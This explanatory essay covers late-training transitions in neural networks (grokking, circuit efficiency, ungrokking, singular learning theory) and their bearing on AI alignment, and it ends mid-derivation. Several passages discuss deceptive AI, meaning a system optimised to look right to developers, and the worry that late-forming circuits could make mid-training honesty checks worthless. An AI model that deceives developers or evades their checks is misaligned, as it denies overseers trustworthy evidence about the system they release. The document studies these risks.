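# Late-training transitions: when neural networks leave early, easy solutions for lower-loss ones

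## The question and the terms needed to discuss it

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in small steps that reduce its prediction error. Most of the improvement usually comes early. In some runs, though, the network uses one method to produce its answers, performs steadily for a long time, and then switches to another. This switch is a late-training transition, and it affects what very long training produces.

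One well-understood example is addition on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 makes 7. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind current language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. They trained it on about 3,800 of the 12,769 possible pairs (30 per cent), making 40,000 passes over them, and tested it on the rest. The network soon answered every training pair correctly, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low because it had memorised its answers. Around the 10,000th pass, its accuracy on the unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100 per cent.

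Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it represents each number as an angle on a circle. Adding two numbers then becomes adding two rotations, which wrap around at 113 automatically. For numbers a and b and each candidate answer c, the network's score is close to a weighted sum of terms of the form cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), for five values of k. All five terms peak when c is the correct remainder, and they partly cancel when it is not. Unlike a set of memorized answers, this rule works on pairs that were never in the training set.

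A network's latent model consists of the internal variables and computations it uses to produce its predictions. The addition network had one latent model early on and another at the end. Both gave the right answer on every training pair, so it is not obvious why the first was replaced. The general question is whether further training replaces a simple latent model that predicts nearly as well as the best one available.

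The question matters in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue what people intend. The essay *Alignment By Default* discusses whether a sufficiently powerful learner, trained without labelled examples, would come to "learn human values" on its own. Suppose it did, and developers then trained it further on labelled examples of those values. A model of how people produced the labels, mistakes included, might predict the labels slightly better than a model of the values themselves. The question is then whether training would replace the model of the values with the slightly better predictor, a change that could do harm.

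### Solutions and transitions

A latent model is distinct from a setting of the weights, because networks with different weights can run the same latent model. Networks can also agree on every training example while running different latent models, and a single network can contain parts of two. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) uses "circuit" for an internal mechanism that turns inputs into answer scores. A memorising circuit stores individual answers, and a generalising circuit computes them by a rule. Both can contribute to the same score, so an apparent replacement of one by the other may be a slow shift in how much each contributes.

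An early easy solution is the first latent model found in training that substantially lowers the loss (the measure of prediction error). Examples include memorising a small table of sums and, in language, predicting the next word from how often pairs of words occur together. *Wormhole Dynamics in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) summarises work by Kalimeris and colleagues showing that, in image recognition, a linear classifier, which adds up weighted inputs, can account for much of a network's early performance. "Easy" means that training finds the solution soon, not that the solution is simple in every sense. The addition network memorised the sums before it learned the rule, although the rule needs smaller weights.

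A late transition is a change from one latent model to another after a period in which performance seemed settled. "Late" is relative to the first solution, so a transition can be late and still occur early in a long training run.

### Minima, saddle points and plateaus

The loss can be pictured as the height of a landscape where each location is one setting of the weights. The gradient points in the direction of steepest ascent, and each training step goes the opposite way. *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures* (Zhang, Saxe and Latham, 2025) defines a fixed point as a location where the gradient is zero, so exact gradient descent that starts there never moves.

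Some fixed points are minima, from which no small step lowers the loss. A minimum is global if no other setting of the weights has lower loss, and otherwise local. A saddle point is a fixed point from which some direction leads to lower loss, even though the gradient there is zero. The function x² − y² has a saddle point at the origin, where the surface curves up along x and down along y. A run that starts slightly off the saddle along y will leave it, but slowly at first, because the gradient nearby is tiny.

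A plateau is a stretch of training in which a loss or accuracy curve barely moves. During a plateau, the network may be at a minimum, moving slowly away from a saddle point, or changing internally in ways that the curve doesn't show. A plateau is therefore poor evidence that a network has reached its final solution. In the addition run, for example, training and test loss both stayed flat from about the 1,400th pass to the 9,400th while the weights were shrinking.

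### Three kinds of loss

The training loss, L(w), is the average prediction error on the training examples, where w stands for all the weights together. For tasks with a fixed list of possible answers the usual measure is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct answer. It is zero for a correct answer given with certainty, and about 0.69 for one given with probability one half. The test loss is the same measure on examples kept out of training. The regularised loss adds a penalty on the size of the weights:

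L(w) + (λ/2)||w||²

Here ||w||² is the sum of the squared weights, and λ sets how much the penalty counts.

Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can still lower its cross-entropy by scaling up its scores, which makes it more confident. Varma and colleagues point out that networks typically do this through larger weights. The training loss then keeps falling towards zero without reaching it, so no model has the lowest training loss. The penalty on large weights counteracts this growth. At a minimum of the regularised loss, the push towards larger weights balances the push towards smaller ones.

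It can also reverse the ranking of two models. In an invented example, the first model has a training loss of 0.0010 and squared weights that sum to 1,000, while the second has a training loss of 0.0012 and squared weights that sum to 400. With λ = 0.00001, the second has the lower regularised loss, at 0.0032 compared with 0.0060 for the first. The first has the lower regularised loss only when λ is below about 0.0000007. These figures don't measure how well either model does on unseen examples.

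### Weight decay as an operation

Weight decay is something a training program does: at every step it shrinks each weight a little towards zero. For plain gradient descent this comes to the same thing as adding the penalty to the loss. The gradient of (λ/2)||w||² is λw, so one step on the regularised loss with learning rate η (the factor that sets the step size) is

w_new = w − η(∇L(w) + λw) = (1 − ηλ)w − η∇L(w).

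The right-hand side is an ordinary step on the training loss together with a multiplication of every weight by 1 − ηλ.

Most transformers train with a different kind of optimiser, and there the equivalence fails. The optimiser Adam gives each weight its own step size by dividing by a running estimate of how large that weight's recent gradients have been. If the penalty is part of the loss, its gradient goes through the same division, and weights with large gradients shrink less than others. Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, proposed the variant AdamW, which takes the shrinking out of the division. In the form that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives, the update is

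w_new = w − η · m/(√v + ε) − ηλw,

where m is a running average of the gradient, v a running average of its square (both corrected for their start at zero), and ε a small constant that prevents division by zero. Every weight now shrinks by the same proportion, whatever its gradients have been.

Loshchilov and Hutter proved that no penalty strength reproduces this behaviour for an optimiser, such as Adam, that scales different weights differently. According to *Correction of Decoupled Weight Decay* (2025), the same is true of gradient descent with momentum, which averages gradients over recent steps. Loshchilov and Hutter did find a matching penalty for the special case in which the scaling never changes. It penalises weights with historically large gradients more heavily. AdamW changes its scaling at every step, so for AdamW this match is only a guide to intuition.

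The addition network was trained using AdamW with λ = 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, so weight decay shrank every weight by 0.1 per cent at each step. A weight with no gradient would lose about 63 per cent of its size in 1,000 steps, so the decay was strong over the 40,000-step run. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* gives λ = 0.1 as typical for large language models, but comparing λ between runs is of little use without also comparing their learning rates.

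For these reasons, "the model with the lowest regularised loss" is a slightly imprecise description of the target for most of the networks that researchers study. The formula is still a good shorthand for the trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the weights small, but it is not reliable for comparing two close solutions when the network was trained with AdamW.

### Repeated passes and fresh data

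The meaning of "lowest loss" also depends on whether training examples repeat. The addition network was trained on the same 3,800 pairs thousands of times. In that setting, memorizing the training set perfectly gives an excellent training loss but may be useless on other examples.

In a single pass over fresh data, the network predicts each example before training on it. The error on each new batch therefore estimates the error on unseen data, so training loss and test loss are nearly equal. Memorizing the answer to one example helps only if something similar appears later. Training in this setting lowers the population loss, the average error over everything the data source could produce.

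Nakkiran, Neyshabur and Sedghi (2020), in *The Deep Bootstrap Framework*, compared the two regimes by training one copy of an image classifier on 50,000 images for 100 passes and another on 5 million different images for one pass, so that both made the same number of updates. Across a range of architectures, the two copies performed about equally well on test images. They stopped the comparison when the first copy's training error fell to 1 per cent because, they argued, a network on repeated data essentially stops changing after that point, while one on fresh data goes on improving.

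The addition network is a counterexample to the first half of that expectation, because its most important change came long after it had fitted its training pairs. A 1 per cent stopping rule would have ended the run before this change. This doesn't contradict the finding about image classifiers, which concerned the period before the networks fitted their training set, but it means that a result about late transitions on repeated data may not carry over to fresh data. Large language models are closer to the fresh-data case. Nakkiran and colleagues counted GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, among the networks too small to fit their enormous training sets.

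### Three cases and three answers

Research on late transitions has concentrated on three cases. In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) used the name grokking for when a network starts to perform well on unseen data long after it has fitted its training data, as in the addition example. This was surprising because researchers usually expect a network trained past its peak to memorise more and do worse on new data, as Communications of the ACM's *Training Neural Networks to Grok* explains.

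An attention head is a part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. Induction heads are attention heads in language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current token (a word or piece of a word) and predict whatever followed it. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) links these heads to in-context learning, which is answering from examples in the prompt. In-weights learning instead draws on associations stored in the model's weights.

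In saddle-to-saddle dynamics, training slows down near one saddle point after another and usually adds one unit of complexity each time. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) describes the resulting loss curve as alternating between long plateaus and sharp drops. For Zhang and colleagues, a unit is a hidden neuron, a convolutional kernel (a small filter that scans an image) or an attention head, and a simple solution is one that needs few units. Simplicity bias is the general tendency of training to find simple solutions first, and sometimes to keep them.

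There are three broad views on whether networks leave early solutions for lower-loss ones. The first is that an early solution lasts only until training finds one that predicts better, however small the gain. The second is that training settles on a compromise, where any further gain in prediction would be outweighed by the larger weights or added complexity it requires. The third is that early solutions persist because the push to leave them is too weak once a network predicts well. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) raises this possibility for a network that stays too long at one saddle point.

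## The view that continued training leaves easy solutions behind

Most people who have argued that better predictors displace early solutions write about AI alignment. They raise this as a danger to plan for but have not measured it, and they tend to argue for only part of the case. John Wentworth explains why networks would initially use simple concepts and what might displace them. A commenter on one of his later posts argues that better predictors replace worse ones whenever a network can represent them. Vivek Hebbar and Evan Hubinger describe what the replacement might look like inside a network.

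### Simple concepts as a result of limited capacity

Wentworth's *Alignment By Default* (2020) begins with a predictor that has no practical limits, a simulation of every molecule in a forest. It would predict everything that trees do, but nothing in it would represent a tree. Finding the trees would require a further rule for picking them out of the molecules. By contrast, many neural networks that learn only to predict have a single neuron, or a simple combination of neurons, that responds to trees.

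Wentworth's explanation is that most facts about a tree make no difference at a distance. The exact positions of its molecules affect the surrounding air, but noise soon swamps the effect. A short description of the tree therefore preserves almost all the information relevant to anything far away. He calls such a summary a natural abstraction if it doesn't depend much on what counts as "far away". A network that uses natural abstractions can make long-range predictions without passing huge amounts of detail through its computation. The molecular simulation passes all the detail along anyway, so natural abstractions don't help it.

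On this account, a network uses the concept of a tree because it lacks the capacity for anything more exact. Wentworth thought real systems would continue to have this limit for the foreseeable future. But his reasoning doesn't imply that a network would keep the concept if it had the capacity for a better predictor.

He gave about a 70 per cent chance that a broad class of predictive systems would end up with a simple internal representation of human values. He later narrowed the claim in the comments, saying he was fairly confident that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are natural abstractions, but much less confident that human values themselves are.

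### A hopeful scenario that depends on poor data

The second half of the essay discusses the risk that, when a network is trained on labelled examples, a model of the labelling process will predict the labels better than a model of people's values. In Wentworth's hopeful scenario, the network already represents human values from its earlier training, so it can easily use that representation to predict the labels. The labels in this scenario are also too noisy for training to reveal the advantage of modelling the labelling process instead.

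This requires labels good enough to single out human values among the network's many concepts, but too poor to reveal the details of how people collected them. Wentworth conceded that "This window may not even exist." He expected most objectives used in practice to fall outside it, because even a little data would distinguish them from real human values.

The window would tend to close as data accumulate. Suppose, as an invented example, that a bias in the raters changes one label in 1,000. A set of 500 labels has a 61 per cent chance of containing no such changes, in which case a model that includes the bias would fit the data no better than one that leaves it out. A set of 50,000 labels would contain about 50. Random mistakes would make the pattern harder to detect, but no model can predict them, so with enough labels the model that includes the bias still does better on average.

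In this scenario, the model of human values stays in place only because evidence is lacking. Wentworth doesn't assume that a working solution is hard to replace, and he expects trouble once the data point to a better predictor. One reviewer in the comments restated the essay's argument in terms of data quantity, saying that a network that has already learned about the world needs fewer labels to learn human values. That is an advantage when labels are scarce, but it is little evidence of which model training will favor when they are plentiful.

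Wentworth gave the hopeful scenario a 10 to 20 per cent chance, assuming the network has a simple representation of human values. He gave the whole route about 10 per cent in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term. These personal estimates don't measure how often training displaces a good early model. The main failure he expected was deception, meaning a system optimised to look right to its developers, and that could happen without any late transition.

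### Better predictors and quantum fields

Wentworth returned to the subject in June 2024 with *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, in which he tried to identify his main disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone. Wentworth guessed that Yudkowsky rejects the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that different learning systems tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts. He gave Yudkowsky a 10 to 20 per cent chance of being right. He also sketched a world where the hypothesis is false, in which the concepts inside AI systems become more alien as the systems become more powerful.

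In the comments, Wentworth described an AI that models the whole world in terms of quantum fields, the basic ingredients of particle physics. It could predict what people say and do without using the concept of a person. He didn't expect a real system to work this way, and the example shows only that good prediction doesn't require human concepts.

Another commenter applied the example to training, arguing that ordinary concepts are not the most useful ones for prediction and that models able to represent better ones "will gravitate towards those" because the training task rewards accuracy. With enough data and a large enough model, the commenter argued, a description of the physical state of the world would predict better than one based on beliefs, intentions and agents, which leave information out. The commenter accepted that nobody could run the quantum-field version and offered it as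 a worst case. The broader claim was that if natural abstraction fails, some models will have access to useful concepts that people lack.

The commenter was concerned about what such a model would do after training. Suppose developers train a model to predict a philosopher's moral judgements. The model could track the philosopher's beliefs, or it could predict the sound waves where the philosopher sits. Both methods give the right answers during training. After the philosopher leaves, the sound waves no longer contain the philosopher's judgements, and there are no new judgements to correct the model. Ordinary test data wouldn't expose the problem, because they were also collected while the philosopher was there.

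Ebenezer Dukakis, who was arguing the other side, gave the clearest restatement in the thread of this view as a claim about late transitions. On this account, a model uses lossy abstractions, meaning summaries that discard detail, early in training because they are an easy way to improve its predictions. Later, if training is on a gigantic scale, the model loses them through catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old. Dukakis thought that developers would meet the problem "very late if ever" and that the resulting failures would be fairly obvious. Dukakis also argued that training on large amounts of English should favour concepts close to those of an English speaker, and that developers would have a strong incentive to fix a model that did badly on data from after its training, because it would cost them money.

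Catastrophic forgetting is an odd mechanism for this scenario. It usually occurs when a model is trained on new data that doesn't exercise an old skill. Here the data needn't change, so the old concepts would disappear only if the new ones made them redundant and keeping them had some disadvantage. A model might instead keep both. Another participant in the thread observed that physicists can still answer mechanics questions without using relativity or quantum effects.

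One commenter suggested that if natural abstraction is false, any model of the world with much lower prediction error than people's has to use very different concepts, which may be fairly simple or very complex. Refining the old concepts would then eventually stop working, and training would be more likely to replace them than to improve them gradually. The commenter gave no evidence that natural abstraction is false.

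Yudkowsky's reply was milder than the position Wentworth had guessed he held. He expected an AI's concepts to overlap noticeably with human ones where the task is purely to predict the natural world, and wouldn't be surprised if an AI had thoughts about electrons. He expected less overlap for concepts about actions, and much less for concepts that depend on the thinker's own internals, such as "easy to understand". His reply didn't address how concepts change during training. A commenter who had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, recalled him saying that the idea of carbon atoms in diamond is a stable concept and that "you don't forget how to ride a bike". The commenter wasn't sure whether Yudkowsky still thought so, but if he did, he would be a poor example of someone who believes that continued training leaves easy solutions behind.

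### New circuits that erase old ones

The thread contains little about how a network would lose its earlier concepts. Hebbar and Hubinger had already sketched a mechanism in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases* (2022). Path dependence is the extent to which the final network depends on the details and order of training. When it is high, circuits that form early tend to survive and shape what forms later. They suggest that one possible reason for low path dependence, where many routes through training lead to much the same network, is that transitions like grokking wipe out the early circuits.

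At the low extreme of path dependence, powerful new circuits would regularly replace older, clumsier ones. Hebbar and Hubinger raise the possibility that "general intelligence circuitry" develops late and removes large parts of the earlier circuitry because it handles more cases per parameter. They call this possibility devastating for the kind of path dependence they discuss.

One of Hebbar and Hubinger's diagrams shows a network that seems to have settled with either component C or component D. Then component E forms and destroys whichever one the network has. Any safety property that depended on C is lost late in training, after it had looked stable. Another diagram also ends in C or D, but the difference between the two outcomes lasts. Hebbar and Hubinger note that a path like the one in grokking might still lead from one of these states to the other, and that training might stop before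 the network takes it. The same network could therefore look strongly path-dependent after a short run and much less so after a long one.

This matters for safety checks because developers may be able to inspect a network halfway through training but not at the end, when it is more capable and harder to understand. Hebbar and Hubinger imagine a method that can confirm that a question-answering system is honest, but only while the system is below some level of intelligence. If early circuits survive, a good result probably still holds for the finished system. If a late component replaces them, the result can be correct when developers run the check but provide no evidence about the system they release. The same risk applies to corrections made halfway through training.

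Hebbar and Hubinger describe themselves as "mostly agnostic" about whether path dependence is high or low, and they ask for experiments. They distinguish the question of how well a half-trained network predicts the finished one from the question of how well one run predicts another, and they leave open how the answers are related. Only the first question bears directly on whether early solutions last. Agreement between runs is not evidence that early solutions are replaced, because every run could find the same easy solution and keep it.

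That limits what we can conclude when a commenter on the post cites induction heads as "a mark against path dependence". The commenter, writing as one of the researchers behind the finding, reported that models across a range of sizes and architectures suddenly form these heads at around the same point in training, a result published by Olsson and colleagues. The commenter added that the researchers hadn't tested every architecture, and that the timing seemed very sensitive to how a model encodes word positions. The result is good evidence that separate runs acquire the same mechanism, but it doesn't establish that the mechanism erases an earlier one.

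Other commenters reported cases in which early training had lasting effects. One suggested that path dependence is low for the loss but moderate to high for particular representations and behaviours. If so, different latent models can reach about the same loss, and the existence of a lower-loss alternative can't explain which one training produces.

### The argument in four premises

The arguments from Wentworth, the 2024 thread, and Hebbar and Hubinger fit together into a single case for replacement, which needs four premises:

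1. The network can represent a latent model that predicts better than its early solution.
2. A downhill path leads from the early solution to the better model, and training follows it.
3. Training lasts long enough to reach the better model.
4. Nothing else in the objective outweighs the gain in prediction.

The view assumes that a network can represent better abstractions than its early ones, and the commenter who brought up quantum fields explicitly limited the claim to such models. This assumption is plausible for most networks, since few have reached the lowest loss that their size allows. But a better latent model may contain the early solution instead of displacing it, which would make the alignment worry much weaker. Research on induction heads tests whether this happens, because a language model that forms them may either discard its earlier word-pair statistics or add to them.

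**A downhill path.** Let F be the whole objective, including any penalty on the weights. For gradient descent with very small steps,

dw/dt = −∇F(w), and therefore dF/dt = −||∇F(w)||² ≤ 0.

Exact gradient descent never raises the objective, so it will not reach the better model if every route there goes uphill at first, however low that model's loss. In practice, training estimates the gradient from small batches of data, and the resulting noise can carry a network over a small rise in the objective.

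Hebbar and Hubinger mention the argument that low-loss paths are always abundant when a network has very many weights. They also give a reason to doubt it: some features consist of several parts that are useless separately. Induction heads are another helpful test because they typically depend on two attention heads in different layers, neither of which is likely to reduce the loss much without the other, yet models form them reliably. Research on saddle-to-saddle dynamics tests the premise more directly by examining whether a plateau has a path along which the loss decreases.

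**Enough training.** The same equation gives a minimum time for a transition, so a downhill path can exist and still be too slow to matter. If the length of the gradient never exceeds g, lowering F by Δ takes at least Δ/g² units of time, or roughly Δ/(ηg²) steps at learning rate η. With Δ, g and η all equal to 0.001, that is a million steps. Halving g quadruples the minimum. This calculation applies to plain gradient descent, not to Adam, which rescales each weight's step.

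Experiments test this premise by varying the amount of data and training. Research on the rise and fall of in-context learning also tests it, since a solution there can work for a long time before the network leaves it. People who think early solutions persist usually reject either this premise or the claim that training follows a downhill path.

**No outweighing cost.** With a penalty on the weights, a better predictor B (with weights w_B) has a lower objective than the early solution A (with weights w_A) only if

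L(w_A) − L(w_B) > (λ/2)(||w_B||² − ||w_A||²).

According to the view that training settles on a compromise, better predictors often fail this test, whether the penalty is on weight size or on complexity. When B needs smaller weights, the right-hand side is negative, and training can favor B even if B has no advantage on the training data.

The addition network appears to be such a case, since its rule needed smaller weights than its memorised answers did. A penalty on large weights could drive the change without improving training loss, so grokking is weaker support for the view than it first seems. Studies of which loss falls during grokking and experiments that remove weight decay both test this explanation. A commenter on Hebbar and Hubinger's post thought that the weight decay in AdamW strongly influences which solutions large models find.

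All four premises also assume a fixed objective. Another commenter there pointed out that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns from the results of its own actions, the model's behaviour affects its later training data. The best predictor at one stage may therefore not be the best at the next.

Even with a fixed objective, the premises imply only that training reaches a better model than the early one. For training to reach the lowest-loss model, the premises would have to hold again at every solution along the way. In *a few thoughts on hyperparams for a better learning theory*, kh claims that gradient descent "strongly does not find global optima", and gives about 95 per cent as a typical confidence for the post's claims. When many runs end with similar losses, kh attributes the similarity to the law of large numbers, not to every run having found the best weights. If that is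 right, a network could leave several easy solutions behind and still finish far from the lowest-loss model.

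## The view that training settles on a compromise between loss and cost

According to the compromise view, other terms in the objective can outweigh a gain in prediction, so the last premise of the case for replacement is false. On this view, a slightly better predictor displaces an early easy solution only if it lowers the prediction loss by more than it raises those other terms.

Researchers have worked out two versions of this view in detail. In the first, the cost is the size of the weights, and the evidence comes from experiments on small transformers. In the second, the cost is a geometric measure of complexity, and the support comes from a theorem about Bayesian statistics.

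### Circuit efficiency

Varma and colleagues call a circuit efficient if it produces large answer scores with small weights. Of two circuits that give the correct answer the same score, the one that does so with the smaller weight norm ||w|| is more efficient.

Once a network has fitted the training data, weight decay limits how far it can raise its scores, and it limits an efficient circuit less than an inefficient one. So if a network contains both a memorising circuit and a more efficient generalising one, training can keep the scores high and reduce the total norm by strengthening the generalising circuit and weakening the memorising one.

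That explains why the network might settle on the rule. To explain why it does so late, Varma and colleagues also assume that the generalising circuit is slower to learn. They built a simulation to check that these assumptions are enough to produce grokking. In it, two fixed lookup tables stand in for the circuits. Both give the right answer on training examples, but on test examples the generalising table is right and the memorising table is confidently wrong. Gradient descent adjusts only how strongly each table contributes to the output. Test loss fell after a long delay when the generalising table was more efficient and slower to learn. It never fell when that table was less efficient than the memorising one, and there was no delay when both tables learned at the same speed.

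The best compromise in this simulation can be a mixture. A table used at strength s has norm P·s^(1/κ), where P is its norm at strength one and κ sets how quickly scores grow with the weights. If the squared norms of the two tables add up, the penalty is proportional to

P_G² · s_G^(2/κ) + P_M² · s_M^(2/κ),

with G for the generalising table and M for the memorising one. Only the total s_G + s_M affects the training loss. Varma and colleagues used P_G = 1, P_M = 2 and κ = 1.2, and with these values the cheapest way to reach any given total is to make the generalising table eight times as strong as the memorising one. With κ above 2, the cheapest way is to use the generalising table alone. They proved that both kinds of outcome can occur in the simulation, but they don't offer it as a quantitative model of real networks, whose circuits aren't fixed tables.

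### The critical dataset size

A memorising circuit has to store something extra for nearly every added training example, so it needs a larger norm to keep its scores up. A rule that already gives the right answer on the new example doesn't have to change. Memorising should therefore need a smaller norm than the rule for the same scores when there are only a handful of examples, but a larger one when there are many. Varma and colleagues call the crossover the critical dataset size, D_crit.

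Their theory also predicts that D_crit doesn't depend on the strength of weight decay, λ, as long as λ is above zero. Changing λ changes how much total weight a network ends up with, but not which circuit produces a higher score from the same amount of weight.

To measure the norm that each kind of circuit needs, Varma and colleagues trained networks that contained only one kind. They trained the memorising networks on addition problems with random answers, which no rule can predict, and the generalising networks on large sets of correct sums. They checked that more than 95 per cent of the size of the generalising networks' scores came from the cosine terms of the known addition rule. Across many runs with different dataset sizes, values of λ and random starting weights, the memorising networks needed a larger norm for the same score as the dataset grew, but the generalising networks did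 not.

The costs varied a lot between random starts, and the memorising networks with the lowest costs were more efficient than the generalising ones. D_crit is therefore a typical value that shifts from run to run. Using random answers may also overstate the cost of memorising. As Varma and colleagues note, a network that memorises real sums can use one stored answer for both 20 + 100 and 100 + 20. It can't do this when the answers are random.

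### Ungrokking

If cost decides between circuits, taking away training examples should be able to make a network abandon a good rule. Varma and colleagues predicted this effect before they looked for it, and named it ungrokking. They trained networks on all 12,769 sums, so that the networks learned the rule, and then continued training them on a small subset. One set of runs used seven subset sizes, from 390 to 1,494 sums, with ten random starts at each size.

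On the smallest subsets, accuracy on the sums outside the subset fell from 100 per cent to nearly zero, while accuracy on the remaining training sums stayed perfect. The network went from keeping the rule to losing it over a narrow range of subset sizes, which was almost the same for every λ they tried. They also found ungrokking on many other arithmetic and symbolic tasks, and for most of these λ did not affect the subset size at which it happened.

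This is the best evidence for the compromise view. The rule still answered every remaining training sum correctly. Varma and colleagues had only removed old examples, not added new data that contradicted the rule, so this isn't the usual kind of catastrophic forgetting. According to the theory, the network dropped the rule because memorising a few hundred answers takes less weight than keeping it.

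But both circuits in these experiments can fit the training set perfectly, so weight norm decides between them. The experiments don't measure how much extra weight norm training will add for a small, lasting gain in prediction. The choice between a model of human values and a model of the raters' mistakes involves that tradeoff. The two models differ in prediction error, so λ should affect which one the network learns.

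### Semi-grokking and the effect of the starting point

Near D_crit the two circuits are about equally efficient, and a network might end up with a mixture of them. It would then improve late in training, but only to middling accuracy on unseen examples, which Varma and colleagues call semi-grokking. Their theory allows this outcome but doesn't require it. They trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 sums each, slightly more than their estimate of D_crit, hoping that the two circuits would balance by chance in some of them. At least six clearly ended in semi-grokking.

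Many other networks stayed at middling accuracy only temporarily. One network, trained on 1,532 sums, reached about 55 per cent accuracy on unseen sums after 8 million passes over its data and stayed there for another 10 million. Then its weight norm suddenly dropped and its accuracy rose to 100 per cent. Varma and colleagues guess that training had found a more efficient version of the rule, and that many of the runs stuck at middling accuracy would have improved with more time. A network that seems to have settled on a compromise may just not have found a more efficient solution yet.

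A network's starting weights also affect which solution it ends with. A network trained from scratch reached about 70 per cent accuracy on unseen sums with roughly 2,000 training sums. Networks that already had the rule ended at about the same accuracy with 800 to 1,000. If training always found the best compromise, the starting point wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues also report that, on small datasets, networks that started with the rule reached a lower training loss than those that started from random weights. They conclude that D_crit is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights and the course of training affect which circuits a network finds. Some of the gap may close with longer training, but these results fit a weaker version of the view, in which training finds a good compromise among the solutions it can reach.

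### The objection from rising weight norms

The efficiency account suggests that the weight norm should fall when a learned rule replaces stored answers, but Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025), in *When Data Falls Short*, report networks that generalise while their norm keeps rising. They trained a small transformer to add or subtract two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. Once it had learned the rule, they used it as the teacher for a second network, the student, which did the same tasks with division by 107. The student learned to match both the correct answers and the teacher's output probabilities, a method called knowledge distillation.

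Students trained with Adam and no weight decay generalised quickly, even from 20 per cent of the possible problems, and their norms rose throughout training. Singh and colleagues conclude that grokking requires neither weight decay nor a falling norm, and that generalising solutions don't necessarily have small norms. They present this as a refutation of the efficiency account.

The result refutes the claim that the norm has to fall, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that rules are more efficient. One circuit is more efficient than another if it reaches the same score with a smaller norm. Singh and colleagues instead compared a network's final norm with its starting norm. Without weight decay, larger scores keep lowering the training loss, so even an efficient circuit's norm can rise. A direct test would train memorising and generalising networks without weight decay and compare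 their norms at equal scores.

The students also had help that ordinary networks don't get, because the teacher's probabilities carry information about the operation. A student that merely stored the correct answers might not match these probabilities well, so distillation may remove the easy memorising solution that competes with the rule. Without a teacher, networks trained with plain Adam on 30 per cent of the problems didn't grok within 15,000 steps.

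Singh and colleagues put the critical dataset size at about 25 per cent of all problems, and ran networks without a teacher for at most 30,000 steps. Varma and colleagues trained a network on 1,532 sums, only 12 per cent of all possible sums, and it still learned the rule after 18 million passes. The set-ups differ, but some of the failures that Singh and colleagues attribute to too little data may be due to too little training.

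Varma and colleagues had already called their reliance on weight decay the biggest limitation of their explanation, because other researchers had seen grokking without it. They speculate that gradient descent has a built-in bias toward efficient circuits, which adds to the effect of weight decay. That would explain grokking without weight decay, but they didn't test it. They also note that efficiency is harder to define for realistic tasks such as language, where no single circuit gets every training example right.

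### Complexity as a cost

The Bayesian version of the view doesn't need weight decay or perfect accuracy. Bayesian learning starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights. It multiplies each of these by the probability that a network with those weights gives to the data, then rescales the results to sum to one. The rescaled probabilities are called the posterior. A latent model corresponds to a region of weight settings, and Bayesian learning favors the model whose region holds the most posterior probability.

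Singular learning theory, which the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed, estimates this for models in which many weight settings compute the same function, as they do in neural networks. For one region, the estimate is

F = −log ∫ e^(−nL(w)) φ(w) dw ≈ nL + c log n.

F is the region's free energy, and a region whose F is lower by k has e^k times as much posterior probability. Here n is the number of independent training examples, and L(w) is the average loss per example at weights w, in nats, the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms. L without (w) is the loss at the best weights in the region. φ(w) is the prior, the integral runs over the region, and log is the natural logarithm. The learning coefficient c measures the region's complexity.

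The term c log n comes from the volume of weight settings with near-minimal loss. If a setting's average loss is within 1/n of the region's best, its total loss over n examples is at most 1 nat worse, so it still contributes to the integral. Settings with much higher loss contribute almost nothing. The volume of settings within ε of the best loss is roughly proportional to ε^c, where c is the learning coefficient. For ε = 1/n, that volume is about n^(−c), so the integral is about e^(−nL) · n^(−c). Its negative logarithm is nL + c log n.

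Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives two small examples. If the loss is w² for a single weight, the settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum form an interval of length 2√ε, so c = 1/2. If the loss is a²b² for two weights, c is again 1/2, because when one weight is zero, the other can change freely without affecting the loss. In classical statistics c is half the number of parameters, but in networks it is often smaller because of such free directions. A low c means many nearby settings work almost equally well, which is different from having few weights or small ones.

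### A worked example

Let A be a simple latent model and B a more complex one that predicts better. B has the lower free energy when

n(L_A − L_B) > (c_B − c_A) log n.

The left side grows in proportion to n and the right side only in proportion to log n, so B overtakes A once n/log n exceeds (c_B − c_A)/(L_A − L_B).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that B's loss is 0.001 nats lower and its learning coefficient is 50 higher. The threshold for n/log n is then 50,000, and n/log n reaches that at roughly 670,000 samples.

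| Samples | B's advantage in fit (nats) | Cost of B's extra complexity (nats) | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 | 461 | A |
| 100,000 | 100 | 576 | A |
| 670,000 | 670 | 671 | about equal |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 691 | B |
| 10,000,000 | 10,000 | 806 | B |

The switch is abrupt. About 11,000 samples past the crossover, the odds already favour B by more than 20,000 to 1. If B's advantage is only 0.0001 nats, the crossover comes at roughly 7.9 million samples, so an advantage one-tenth as large needs about twelve times as much data.

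On this version of the view, the compromise is temporary, because with enough data any real gain in prediction outweighs the added complexity. With a trillion independent samples, a gain of little more than a billionth of a nat would outweigh an extra complexity of 50. Language models train on enormous amounts of text, although neighbouring words are far from independent samples.

A fixed penalty on the weights works differently. Suppose that the prior for each weight is a bell curve around zero with variance σ². Dividing the negative logarithm of the posterior by n gives, apart from a constant,

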